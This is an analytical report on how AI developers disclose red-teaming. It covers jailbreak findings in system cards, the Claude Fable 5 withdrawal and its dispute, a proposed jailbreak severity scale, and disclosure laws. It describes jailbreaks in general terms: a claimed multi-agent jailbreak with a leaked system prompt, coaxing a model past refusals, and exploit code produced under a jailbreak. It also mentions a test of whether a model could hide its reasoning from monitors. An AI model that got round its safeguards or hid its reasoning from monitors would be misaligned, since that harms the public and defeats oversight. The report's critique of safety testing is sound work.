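In the card's executive summary, Anthropic states more broadly that it has found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1. Anthropic rates severity on four scales: how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond what they can already do, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much human effort it takes to turn it into a real attack, and how easily an attacker could discover it. Anthropic's example of a critical jailbreak is severe on all four scales, because it is easy to find and use and works across tasks on a model that gives attackers a lot of help.

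A jailbreak could therefore be quite serious without being critical. For example, one that worked on every task might fall short of critical because it took an expert several weeks to find. The card's section on safeguard testing gives no count of these less severe jailbreaks. Trajectory Labs found no universal jailbreak, but Anthropic does not say whether 10a Labs or its own staff found one. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 three weeks later, it again reported no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak and described the model's cyber safeguards as comparably robust to those of Fable 5.1. Readers can learn from this phrase that the worst case has not turned up, but a count at each level of severity would be much more informative.

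### The automated attacker

Anthropic describes "rewind-attacker", its automated attacker with a limit of 400 calls, in more detail than it does any of the human testers. The system's tasks include ransomware, data theft, exploitation of known flaws, remote control of an infected machine and self-replication. Checking each goal automatically avoids most of the arguments about judgement that the Trajectory Labs sessions raise.

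Anthropic also lists what it has changed since its previous report. It removed two tasks that no longer worked in its new test environment, added seven, introduced a monitor for escapes from that environment, and moved the check for cheating to a newer model. It then ran the whole set of tasks eight times on each of four models and concluded that Fable 5.1 was about as robust as Fable 5.

Rerunning the older models was necessary because earlier scores came from a different set of tasks. SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* reports that, at the launch of Fable 5, the attacker succeeded 5.4% of the time, compared with 56.6% against Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic said then that the tasks were mostly simple and unrepresentative of real cyber use, some as basic as encrypting files on a remote server. The large drop suggests that the classifiers substantially reduced the attacker's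 success on such tasks, but it is little evidence of how they would perform against a skilled person pursuing a complicated attack. Human tests matter most for attacks of that kind, which is also where Anthropic publishes least about how the tests were done.

An ordinary explanation for this imbalance is that a company has to specify an automated attacker's call limit, tasks and success check before the program can run, so it only has to copy them into the card. It has to collect information about human red-teamers deliberately, and some of that information belongs to a contractor. But collecting it would take little work, since a firm that reports 74 hours presumably knows who worked them.

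### The human biology exercises

Anthropic tells readers more about the people who tested for biological and chemical risks. It names their fields, publishes the scale they used and charts their individual ratings. Some of the biologists had also tested Mythos 5, and they rated the new model as equal or worse. Their comparison is more informative than one between the averages of two different panels, because the same people applied the same standards to both models.

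The text omits how many biologists took part and how long any of the experts worked. Anthropic describes its panels as "internal and external" in one place and the expert red-teaming as internal in another, so it is unclear how many of the experts were independent of the company.

The card also describes an exercise Anthropic ran with Frontier Design Group. Five biologists with doctorates worked with experts in using language models and had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Two of the five teams included plant disease specialists, and the other three had general microbiologists. The specialist teams scored slightly higher overall, but the graders could not reliably tell which plans came from them, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Frontier Design Group concluded that the generalists had largely overcome their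 lack of expertise, and Anthropic agreed.

Five teams are too few to support a firm conclusion about expertise. The card also describes no team that worked without the model, which is a larger problem. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without it, but they had just spent 16 hours using the model and may not be good judges of that. The generalists may have nearly matched the specialists because of the model, or because the task depended less on specialist knowledge than the organisers expected.

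In a third exercise, scientific fellows at Anthropic tried for the first time to design a new or enhanced agent capable of mass harm. The model contributed substantially to the design, but the plans had significant gaps and reviewers rated them only marginally feasible. The fellows had to use their own expertise to ask questions that produced useful answers. Anthropic does not say how many fellows took part.

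Across the exercises, testers found that the model made errors of scale by a factor of ten or more, and that some of its figures for doses and yields were guesses. The model also tended to return to the same design however they prompted it. Anthropic says some of these faults may be more pronounced in the helpful-only version the testers used. If so, the exercises may underestimate what an attacker could do with a jailbroken copy of the finished model.

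Anthropic used these findings to decide whether the model had crossed its higher threshold for biological risk, which a model crosses if it can stand in for the rare experts a team would need to develop a new weapon. It concluded, with some acknowledged uncertainty, that the model had not, citing weak original ideas, poor strategic judgement and errors that only an expert would catch. For several of its automated tests, Anthropic states in advance what score would be notable. On two long virology tasks, for instance, that score was 0.80, and the model scored 0.81 and 0.87. Anthropic sets no such score for the human exercises. Ratings of 4 from a panel would presumably have caused alarm, but it is unclear what result in the crop exercise, if any, would have changed the decision.

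### The November cards

Anthropic repeated the team exercise with more participants for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which it released on 9 November. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the results at length in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. There were two scenarios, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one about rare earths, with 16 participants in each. Thirteen participants in the first and 14 in the second said they could not have completed the task in 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that the submitted work would have taken 15 working days without the model, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

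The estimate in working days is easier to interpret than a rating from 0 to 4, but it is still an estimate, not a comparison with people who worked unaided. Anthropic also reported that teams had significant trouble with the product and its tools. These problems may have lowered the scores for reasons unrelated to the model's knowledge, and an attacker with better tools might not have them.

Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that the model stayed below the higher threshold but objects that nobody outside the company knows what number would have crossed it. He also doubts that the method would catch a sudden jump in ability before it happened. The first objection matters more for reporting, because even complete answers to the nine questions would not tell a reader whether the developer had decided beforehand what would count as a bad result. A developer that had not decided this can describe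 each modest increase as still too small to matter, and may sincerely believe it.

### What OpenAI discloses about GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's case for Astra's resistance to jailbreaks relies heavily on automated attackers. For one test, programs including GPT-Red wrote a fixed set of prompts about biology, violence and cybersecurity, designed to defeat earlier GPT models. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training, a good check on whether the model learned a general defence or only memorised particular attacks. In a second test, attackers could read each reply and change their approach over several turns. Astra passed at a given number of attempts only if it gave no harmful help in any of them. OpenAI ran both tests without classifiers or other production safeguards, so they measure only the model's trained refusals.

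The choice of attacks makes Astra's improvement look larger than it probably is. OpenAI acknowledges that earlier models were bound to do badly on the fixed prompts, which were built to beat them. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), posted two days before the card, omits this caution when it reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in cyber jailbreak tests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. If these figures come from the same kind of prompts, part of the gap comes from how OpenAI chose the prompts. Benchmarks built from competition attacks favour newer models for the same reason.

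OpenAI's launch posts say little about human red-teamers. One refers to a programme of internal and external red-teaming, and the other, *Safety overview* (2026), mentions difficult requests drawn partly from "adversarial human red-teaming". Neither names a tester or gives a number of people, hours or successful attacks, so readers can't tell whether the exercise was large and expert or small. Some vagueness is normal in a summary, but many more people will read these posts than the system card.

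The card's term "expert-led assessments" could easily mislead readers, because Astra carried out all the attacks itself. OpenAI's experts set the goal, gave Astra source code and standard research tools, and let it run with as many as 64 subordinate agents. They supervised for safety and checked the results, but were not allowed to suggest ideas or steer the research. Astra broke into a browser in 29 hours. The experts then noticed that this version of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public release, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack, which took another 12 hours. Astra also gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary account within 12 hours.

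These are hours of a model's work, so they are not comparable with Trajectory Labs' 74. The tests also differed in purpose. Trajectory Labs tested whether safeguards would stop an attacker, while OpenAI tested what an attacker would gain if they did not. OpenAI's account usefully reports both the early success against a weaker target and the later success, and it makes clear what the experts were forbidden to do. It omits how many experts there were and how many other targets, if any, Astra attempted.

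Outside organisations also tested Astra, and one result seems to conflict with OpenAI's. The security company Irregular reported that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges in finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but observed no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI's experts, however, had watched Astra succeed against software that OpenAI describes as hardened. The two companies may have defined "hardened" differently, or OpenAI may have given the model more time and more agents. The card does not name the products, so readers cannot tell which explanation is correct.

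SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, received a pre-release version of Astra, a helpful-only version and two versions with safeguards. Its work covered knowledge, independent laboratory-style tasks, refusals and manual evaluation. The card's summary gives scores for knowledge and the tasks but omits the findings from the refusal tests and manual evaluation, which would be most useful in a report on safeguards.

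OpenAI was more forthcoming about the limits of a UK AISI test of whether Astra could hide its reasoning from monitors. According to the card, the institute had limited time and could not complete its tests on agents, and up to 80% of the summaries of Astra's reasoning were missing in long simulated cyberattacks. These details help readers avoid mistaking an unfinished test for a reassuring one. Both cards describe such limits for few of their human exercises.

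The two cards overlap closely only in their results on nearly the same Gray Swan prompt-injection benchmark. Attacks succeeded within fifteen attempts 8.5% of the time against Astra and 1.0% of the time against Fable 5.1, though the models had different safeguards switched on. No comparable figures exist for human testing, because the companies used different testers, tasks and definitions of success.

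OpenAI keeps a change log at the top of its card. In September it corrected some health scores, removed a chart it considered confusing, and added appendices on two later models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Dated corrections are good practice and would be especially useful for red-teaming results, because outsiders keep finding jailbreaks after a card comes out.

### The case for withholding detail

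The most serious reason for developers not to publish everything is that some of the material is dangerous. OpenAI, for example, tests its biological safeguards with three detailed scenarios it built, each with a different pathogen and kind of attacker. It has shown them to selected outside organisations but otherwise keeps them private. Withholding them seems right, because a scenario realistic enough to be a good test could also serve as a plan for an attack.

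A second reason is that details about safeguards can help people get around them. OpenAI describes the safeguards section of its card as a public summary of a longer internal report, which contains information that attackers might use. It also withheld the names of the products Astra broke into, because some systems may still have the flaws. Once the maintainers have fixed a flaw and users have installed the fix, naming the product does little harm, and OpenAI could add the name to its change log.

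Confidentiality can protect testers as well as companies. A tester who has spent weeks trying to plan a biological attack with a model's help may not want their name attached to that work, and a contractor may regard its methods as its main asset. Developers also have a commercial reason to disclose less, since a system card that describes many near misses could put off customers, especially if competitors publish less. That reason is understandable but a poor justification, because a safety report is meant to let others assess the product's risks.

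Most of what the two cards leave out falls under none of these reasons. For each question, the table shows what a developer might fairly withhold and what it could still publish.

| Question | Fair to withhold | Safe to publish |
|---|---|---|
| Who tested | Names of individuals, or of a firm that asks for anonymity | The kind of organisation and who paid it |
| How many people | Nothing | The number |
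| Expertise | Details that would identify someone in a small field | Fields, experience and past success against similar safeguards |
| How long | How quickly testers found a break that still works | Total hours worked by people |
| Version and safeguards | Classifier settings and known gaps | Which layers were on, and how the version differed from the release |
| Instructions | Dangerous questions and scenarios | The general task, the limits and any examples given |
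| Who judged, and how | Answer keys with dangerous facts | The judge, the threshold and any disputed cases |
| What they found | Working methods, and affected products until a fix is in place | The number, severity and general type of breaks |
| What changed | Details that would help someone avoid the fix | Whether there was a fix and whether it survived a new test |

Confidentiality is weakest as a reason for withholding the number of people who tested a model, since it is hard to see how an attacker could use the fact that six people tested it instead of sixty. OpenAI and Anthropic already publish such numbers for people whose test scores they compare with a model's. OpenAI reports that 19 scientists with doctorates and more than a year of laboratory experience set the human baseline on one biology test, and that 12 experts set it on another. Anthropic reports that 57 people had taken a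 test of genetic sequence design. If companies can describe test-takers in this much detail, confidentiality is not a convincing reason to say nothing about red-teamers.

Anthropic's account of the 11 candidate breaks also weakens the security argument for withholding the size of the testing team. The account describes the testers' methods in general terms. That description is more useful to an attacker than the team's size would be, and Anthropic evidently judged it safe to publish.

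If developers publish hours and head counts, they might start to compete on them. A developer could buy 5,000 hours from inexperienced testers and report a more impressive number than one that paid for 200 hours from the best jailbreakers available. This risk is a reason to publish testers' expertise and past results alongside the hours.

Restrictions on access can limit what the public learns even when the developer hides nothing in its report. Anthropic says that, as its models become more capable, external evaluations must run with its blocking classifiers switched on. Anthropic introduced this rule for security, and the rule also makes some tests more realistic. But outside testers who cannot switch off the classifiers cannot measure how much of the protection comes from them, so they must rely on the developer's own figures for the model without them.

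A developer can let an independent reviewer read material that has to stay private and report whether it changes the conclusion. METR has done this with Anthropic's reports on the risk of misaligned models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists the scope of redactions among the subjects on which the company had changed its policy. Independent review would also suit OpenAI's internal report on Astra's safeguards, which the company's leadership used to decide that the model was safe enough to release. The reviewer could say whether the public summary describes that report fairly and whether it omits any test that went badly.

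## What happened after release: the Claude Fable 5 case

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and announced that its red-teaming had found no universal jailbreak. Three days later, it withdrew the model from all customers because of a US government order, which followed a report that researchers had jailbroken the model. The model returned on 1 July. Few red-teaming claims have been tested so publicly. The record is fairly complete, though most of it comes from Anthropic.

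### The launch claim and the tests behind it

In its launch announcement, Anthropic wrote that an external bug bounty had "produced no universal jailbreaks in over 1,000 hours of testing". It added that the outside red-teaming organisations it worked with "failed to find any universal jailbreaks on long-form agentic tasks so far", although UK AISI had made progress towards one in a brief initial test. In such tasks, the model uses software tools to carry out many steps of an attack instead of just answering a question.

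According to the system card that Anthropic published the same day, those 1,000 hours came from a public bounty on an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, with safeguards similar to Fable 5's. Only a much smaller private bounty tested Fable 5 itself. eWeek's *Anthropic Releases Claude ‘Fable 5’ Publicly, Keeps Mythos 5 for Select Partners* reported that people had spent the 1,000 hours attacking Fable 5, as many readers would assume.

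| Tester | System attacked | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public bounty, run with Gray Swan | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts | Two jailbreaks that each worked on one task |
| Private bounty, run with Gray Swan | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreaks |
| UK AISI | Fable 5's launch safeguards | A few hours, then about two days | Answers to single questions about cyberattacks, then some steps of longer attacks |
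| Trajectory Labs | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Five days adapting one attack, about five on another method | A working attack on a Firefox flaw, and some simpler tasks |
| 10a Labs | Probably Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 20 hours | No success on a ransomware task |
| ALICE | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Not stated | No task completed, but inconsistent blocking of borderline requests |
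| Unnamed partner | Fable 5's launch safeguards | 30 public jailbreaks | No harmful answers to single requests |

The 1,000 hours are also an estimate. Anthropic believed that the 100,000 attempts made by 5 June represented "on the order of 1,000 hours of effort", or about 36 seconds each. The true figure could be several hundred hours, so "over 1,000" is more definite than the card supports, although the bounty continued past the launch. At the same pace, the 2,000 submissions in the private bounty would represent about 20 hours of work on Fable 5.

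Using Opus 4.8 as a stand-in was a reasonable way to test the classifiers. Anthropic chose tasks that models of about that level could usually complete, so failure to complete one would normally mean the safeguards had worked. However, Anthropic had to train the defence's probe separately for each model, and it acknowledges that the two systems were not identical. Bounty participants also had no API access for heavily automated attacks and could not rewind a conversation after a block. Even without these limits, 1,000 hours would be too few to rule out a universal jailbreak that takes several hundred hours to find.

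The phrase "on long-form agentic tasks" is an important qualification. Within a few hours, UK AISI had a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two more days, the institute could sometimes get the model to take several steps of an attack, but could not reliably get a complete one. Anthropic had good reason to concentrate on long tasks, because these would let criminals misuse the model on a large scale. But a reader who remembered only "no universal jailbreak" would not know that the institute had made this much progress.

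Anthropic also predicted in the card that its classifiers would withstand "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts". UK AISI had partial success sooner than that, but warned that its work was unfinished and that the time it took did not measure how strong the safeguards were.

### A jailbreak claim and Anthropic's reply

Shortly after the launch, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed on X to have "liberated" Fable 5. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Pliny said the attack used several AI agents and produced useful information on cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation. Pliny also posted screenshots and what appeared to be the model's system prompt.

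An Anthropic spokesperson told SecurityWeek that Pliny had not jailbroken Fable 5's safety systems. In Anthropic's view, Pliny had coaxed the model into continuing after it refused, which is possible with nearly all language models, but had not defeated the separate classifiers that guard against the worst risks. The company also said that some of the answers had not come from Fable 5 and that the others contained only general, publicly available information. It said it had reviewed recent use of the model and found no evidence that anyone had bypassed the safeguards to produce dangerous content.

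This reply is convincing for cybersecurity and chemistry, where the classifiers are the main protection. The answers from another model may well have come from the fallback model, Opus 4.8, which would mean the classifier had worked. The reply is less convincing for psychological manipulation, which Anthropic's launch announcement does not list among the subjects the classifiers cover. For such subjects, the model's trained refusals matter more, and Anthropic itself counts them among its safeguards. Outsiders could not check most of this, because only Anthropic could tell which model had written each answer.

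### The order of 12 June

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, even if they lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company could not reliably check users' nationality immediately, so it cut off access for everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's guide for clients, calls the order an escalation in the use of export controls on AI.

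*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, gives the fullest account of the government's side. It reports that officials heard within days of the launch that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had jailbroken Fable 5, apparently to extract information useful for cyberattacks. The Commerce Department issued the order when Anthropic did not immediately fix the problem and disable access. The administration said the jailbreak report came from a "highly credible trusted partner". According to CNAS, the government had never before used these powers to restrict an AI model.

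Anthropic disagreed publicly the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company wrote that the letter gave no details and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to review and fix code. Anthropic had seen a demonstration that found a few minor, already known flaws, and said other public models could find them without a jailbreak. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a transparent legal process. It argued that if findings like this one justified a withdrawal, no developer could release a new model.

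CNAS implies that Anthropic had a chance to act before the order, while Anthropic says it was told very little. Both could be true if officials demanded a fix without giving Anthropic enough detail to make one.

In the statement, Anthropic also made stronger claims about testing than it had in the launch announcement. It now cited "thousands of hours in total" of red-teaming by governments, private organisations and its own teams, but did not say how many hours each contributed. It also wrote that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, a claim it had limited to long-form agentic tasks in the launch announcement.

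The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gave more detail about the Amazon report. Fable 5 had identified several software flaws and had written code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's statement of 12 June had mentioned only that the model identified flaws. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, could produce the same demonstration.

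Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic also reports that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, a security newsletter article, reports that CAISI verified the 99% figure, but Anthropic does not say this in its post.

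### What counts as a jailbreak

Much of the disagreement was about what to call the finding and how much it mattered. Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, which creates what it calls a safety margin around dangerous requests. In its terms, a *minor* jailbreak gets into this margin, or sometimes a little beyond it. A *narrow harmful* jailbreak unlocks one specific dangerous behaviour, and a *universal* jailbreak unlocks a whole class of them. Anthropic considered all jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported by 30 June to be minor.

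Amazon's researchers had clearly got past a safeguard, because Anthropic agreed that the classifiers were supposed to block what they did. It is less clear whether the result was minor. In a later post, Anthropic classes finding flaws that other tools can already find as "low-risk dual use", some of which it expects to allow. It classes developing exploits as "high-risk dual use", which Fable 5 should block. Anthropic's description is defensible, because a demonstration that a flaw is real may be far from a usable weapon. But the demonstration is at least closer to the high-risk category than the rest of the report is.

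Anthropic's best argument is that the jailbreak gave attackers nothing they could not get elsewhere. Its comparison with other models is good evidence for this, but only for the flaws in Amazon's report. In harder code, Fable 5 might have found flaws that weaker models would miss, and Anthropic does not say whether it tried the jailbreak on such code. An official deciding whether to leave the model online would reasonably want to know what else attackers could do with the jailbreak.

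UK AISI's pre-launch results are also hard to describe as minor, though Anthropic may have meant only jailbreaks reported after the release.

The sources also differ on what makes a jailbreak "universal". Anthropic's system card defines a universal jailbreak as one that unblocks most or all cyber tasks, while the company's 12 June statement refers to a wide range of cyber capabilities. CNAS calls a jailbreak universal if the same added text gets forbidden answers to many different requests. UK AISI's jailbreak for single questions might meet CNAS's definition but not the system card's.

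### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale scores a jailbreak on four axes. The idea for the scale comes from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates ordinary software flaws from 0 to 10.

| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
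|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools | Other tools can do the same | It produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | How many targets and kinds of attack it works on | A single flaw | Many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much work turns the known technique into an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | One or two attempts |
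| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted finder keeps it secret | Already public |

Adding the four scores gives a provisional level: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. If capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak gets CJS-0, however broad or well known it is.

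Reviewers can raise the provisional level but not lower it. They might raise it because one output is dangerous enough on its own to need a response, because no fix is likely soon, or because the jailbreak is worse when combined with another known weakness.

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw that month, when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been large and the jailbreak would have received a serious rating. If a jailbroken model finds the same flaw today, the rating is CJS-0, because every scanner already detects it and the capability gain is zero.

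The example also helps explain why reviewers can raise a level. If the 2021 technique had worked only on Log4Shell and its finder had kept it secret, it would have scored zero for breadth and possibly zero for discoverability, lowering the total. But it would also have revealed an unknown critical flaw in software used around the world, which is one of the reasons Anthropic gives for raising a level.

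If Anthropic is right that other models could do everything in Amazon's report, the jailbreak that led to Fable 5's withdrawal would score zero for capability gain and be rated CJS-0. That rating may be correct, but Anthropic developed the scale during its dispute with the government, and its main argument in that dispute is now the first step in the scoring.

The rule against lowering a level offers less protection than it seems to, because a reviewer who scores capability gain as zero has already determined the result. That score depends on which other tools the reviewer chooses for comparison, and it falls as other developers release more capable models or models with weaker safeguards. This comparison makes sense for estimating how much harm one jailbreak adds. But if every developer uses its competitors' least safeguarded products as the baseline, jailbreaks across the industry could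 get low ratings while attackers get increasing help.

### Criticism and later use

Resilient Cyber considers the four axes a reasonable start but warns against repeating the mistakes made with CVSS. For years, US federal agencies used CVSS scores to decide how quickly to fix software flaws, although the scores don't show whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or whether attackers can reach the affected system. The government has since replaced those rules with a decision process based on more of the context. The CJS scale has a similar gap, because a jailbreak of a customer-service chatbot could get the same rating as one of an agent that controls a company's servers.

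Developers can't know how every customer uses a model, so customers would have to add this context themselves. Resilient Cyber expects that most won't, because most did not do so with CVSS.

The newsletter's writer also objects to companies maintaining the scale by which others judge their products, and would prefer an independent body such as the security organisation OWASP, which is developing its own scoring system for AI vulnerabilities. The writer is a founding member of that project and so has a stake in it, but the concern about independence is sound. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that developers already contest the severity of jailbreaks that outsiders bring them and decide on their own when to update their safeguards.

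CNAS proposed a different scheme four days before Anthropic published its first outline. CAISI and the National Security Agency would run the process, reproduce each reported jailbreak and test it on other developers' models. They would then rate its universality, the danger of what it unlocks, its availability and its *depth*, meaning whether it works for one question, a conversation or a long agentic task. Anthropic's scale doesn't rate depth separately, although depth was the main limit on UK AISI's jailbreak. A government process would make it harder for a developer to choose a convenient baseline, but the agencies would need enough technical staff to test jailbreaks quickly.

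By September, Anthropic was using the scale's term "critical" in its card for Fable 5.1. In November, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, proposed a rating system modelled on CVSS. It grades jailbreaks on capability gains, scope and ease of deployment (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). These criteria closely resemble three of Anthropic's axes, which suggests some agreement on what to measure but does not by itself show that the Forum adopted Anthropic's draft.

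### What testing before release could have prevented

On 30 June, Anthropic still knew of no universal jailbreak for Fable 5, so its central claim still held, but the public had been able to use the model for only about three days. FAR.AI's tests that summer also found none. A criminal who found one would have had strong reason to keep it secret, so one could have gone unreported.

Tests before release had already found weaknesses similar to the one that later caused trouble. Both successful attempts in the public bounty involved simpler tasks that could also help defenders, and ALICE had reported that borderline requests were blocked inconsistently. Amazon's report concerned the same kind of borderline request, though not necessarily the same technique. Anthropic therefore had evidence that its safeguards were unreliable for such requests, and it released the model because it considered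 these failures acceptable.

More hours of red-teaming would probably not have prevented the suspension. Anthropic and the government had worked together on testing before launch, but they evidently had not agreed on how serious a jailbreak had to be to justify withdrawing the model. Anthropic has since promised government partners earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and faster notice of significant jailbreaks. These changes should help only if the two sides also agree in advance how to respond to a given finding.

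The case provides much weaker evidence about whether testing made Fable 5 safer. Anthropic used attacks from its automated red-teamers to train the classifiers, so the testing probably did improve them, but nobody released an untested version for comparison. Fable 5 is also well documented largely because its release led to a public dispute. To learn how often red-teaming claims turn out to be true, researchers would have to follow every major release for the same length of time, including the many that never make the news.

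## Reporting laws, proposed standards and audits of published reports

Readers could check Anthropic's launch claim about Fable 5 only because the company published the details in its system card. Laws in California and the European Union now require developers to report some of their safety testing, but not to tell the public how many people attacked a model, what those people knew or what instructions they followed. Researchers have proposed standards that call for more disclosure, but these are voluntary.

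| | California: SB 53 | EU: AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, with the fullest duties for those earning over $500 million a year | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 operations |
| To whom | The public, plus some reports to the state's Office of Emergency Services | Mainly the EU's AI Office |
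| What is public | A safety framework, and a transparency report for each new model | Summaries, where these are necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk |
| What the company may remove | Whatever it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to obey other laws | Material that would weaken safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information |
| Enforcement | The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation | The European Commission can impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

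### California

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The law firm Goodwin (2025) describes it as the first law of its kind in the United States and as milder than a bill Newsom vetoed in 2024.

When a large developer releases a new frontier model, its transparency report must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". This is the closest the law comes to a rule on reporting red-teaming. A developer that relied on red-teaming to assess a catastrophic risk would have to summarise the findings, but one sentence naming an outside firm and its conclusion would arguably be enough, because the law does not require head counts, hours or instructions. The requirement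 also does not cover most red-teaming for everyday harms such as hate speech or bad medical advice, because a catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

Some information goes only to the state. Large developers send the Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. In its analysis of the bill, the California Legislature (2025) also lists reports of critical safety incidents to the same office.

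A company that redacts part of a published document must describe "the character and justification" of the redaction as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years. Readers therefore learn that something was removed. However, the rule applies only to what a company has written down, so it doesn't require a company to disclose that it left the number of testers out of a report from the start.

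SB 53 also forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time. This should discourage developers from inventing or exaggerating tests. It may also discourage detail, since a precise claim about hours or expertise is more likely to turn out false than a vague reference to "extensive red-teaming". Requiring developers to report the numbers would remove the advantage of being vague.

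GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes the law as trusting companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while giving government bodies the power to verify what they say. A further bill, the proposed Assure Act, would add more verification by placing third-party safety auditors in major AI companies. It would also extend the state's rules to more companies and to the development of models (Washenko, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*, December 2026). The auditors could in principle read red-teaming records that the public never sees.

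### The European Union

The EU AI Act explicitly requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, "including conducting and documenting adversarial testing". Their technical documentation must describe in detail how they carried out any internal or external adversarial testing, and the Act gives red-teaming as an example. The AI Office can ask for this documentation, but providers do not have to publish it.

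The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) explains how a company can meet these duties. Signing is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show that it complies with the Act in some other way. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts more than two dozen signatories by December 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and does not list Meta.

Under the Code's safety and security chapter, a signatory sends the AI Office a report on each model. The report must explain how the company ran and scored its evaluations, and red-teaming is one of the methods the Code names. It must also describe the access and resources that internal teams and outside evaluators received, and include "at least five random samples of inputs and outputs" from each relevant evaluation. Random samples are a good safeguard because a developer cannot choose the transcripts that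 make its model look best.

With all this information, the AI Office should be able to tell a serious red-teaming exercise from a token one, even though the Code does not specifically ask for the number of testers. The public will usually see much less. Signatories publish a summary only where that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and the summary could cover red-teaming in a single paragraph.

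The Act's duties for these models began in August 2025, and its timetable gave the Commission the power to fine providers from August 2026. As of December 2026, it was too early to tell whether the threat of fines improves the reports.

### Federal guidance and other states

At the US federal level, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 asked for more than California does. It required developers of the most powerful models to give the government the results of their red-team tests. It defined AI red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in ...". *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* criticises this definition for leaving open who should take part, what resources they need and how to report the results. President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, so how well it would have worked is unknown.

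The order had also told federal agencies to write guidance. In 2024 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets technical standards, published a profile on the risks of generative AI. It advises that the quality of red-teaming depends on the team's background and expertise. NIST's guidance is voluntary. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* reports that when NIST asked for public comments on red-teaming, even firms with experience of it asked for concrete guidance.

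New York and Illinois have since passed frontier AI laws. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the Washington think tank AEI, groups them with California's as laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. These are general duties, under which red-teaming is one of several kinds of evidence.

### Questions for a red team

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* contains the most detailed list of questions written for red-teaming, covering the whole exercise from planning to repairs.

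| Stage | What the questions cover |
|---|---|
| Before: the target | The version of the model, its existing safeguards and the stage of development |
| Before: the danger | The threat model, the specific weakness sought, why it took priority and how much risk is acceptable |
| Before: success | The standard of comparison, and whether someone else could reproduce the exercise |
| Before: the team | How the organiser chose members, how diverse they are, how many are internal and external, their expertise, likely blind spots and incentives |
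| During | Time, computing power, instructions, access to the model, permitted methods and any automated tools |
| After: reporting | What documents exist, who may read them and why any details are withheld or delayed |
| After: results | Time, money, computing power and expertise used, and whether the exercise met its own criteria |
| After: fixes | What the developer will change, who is responsible and how anyone will check that the change worked |

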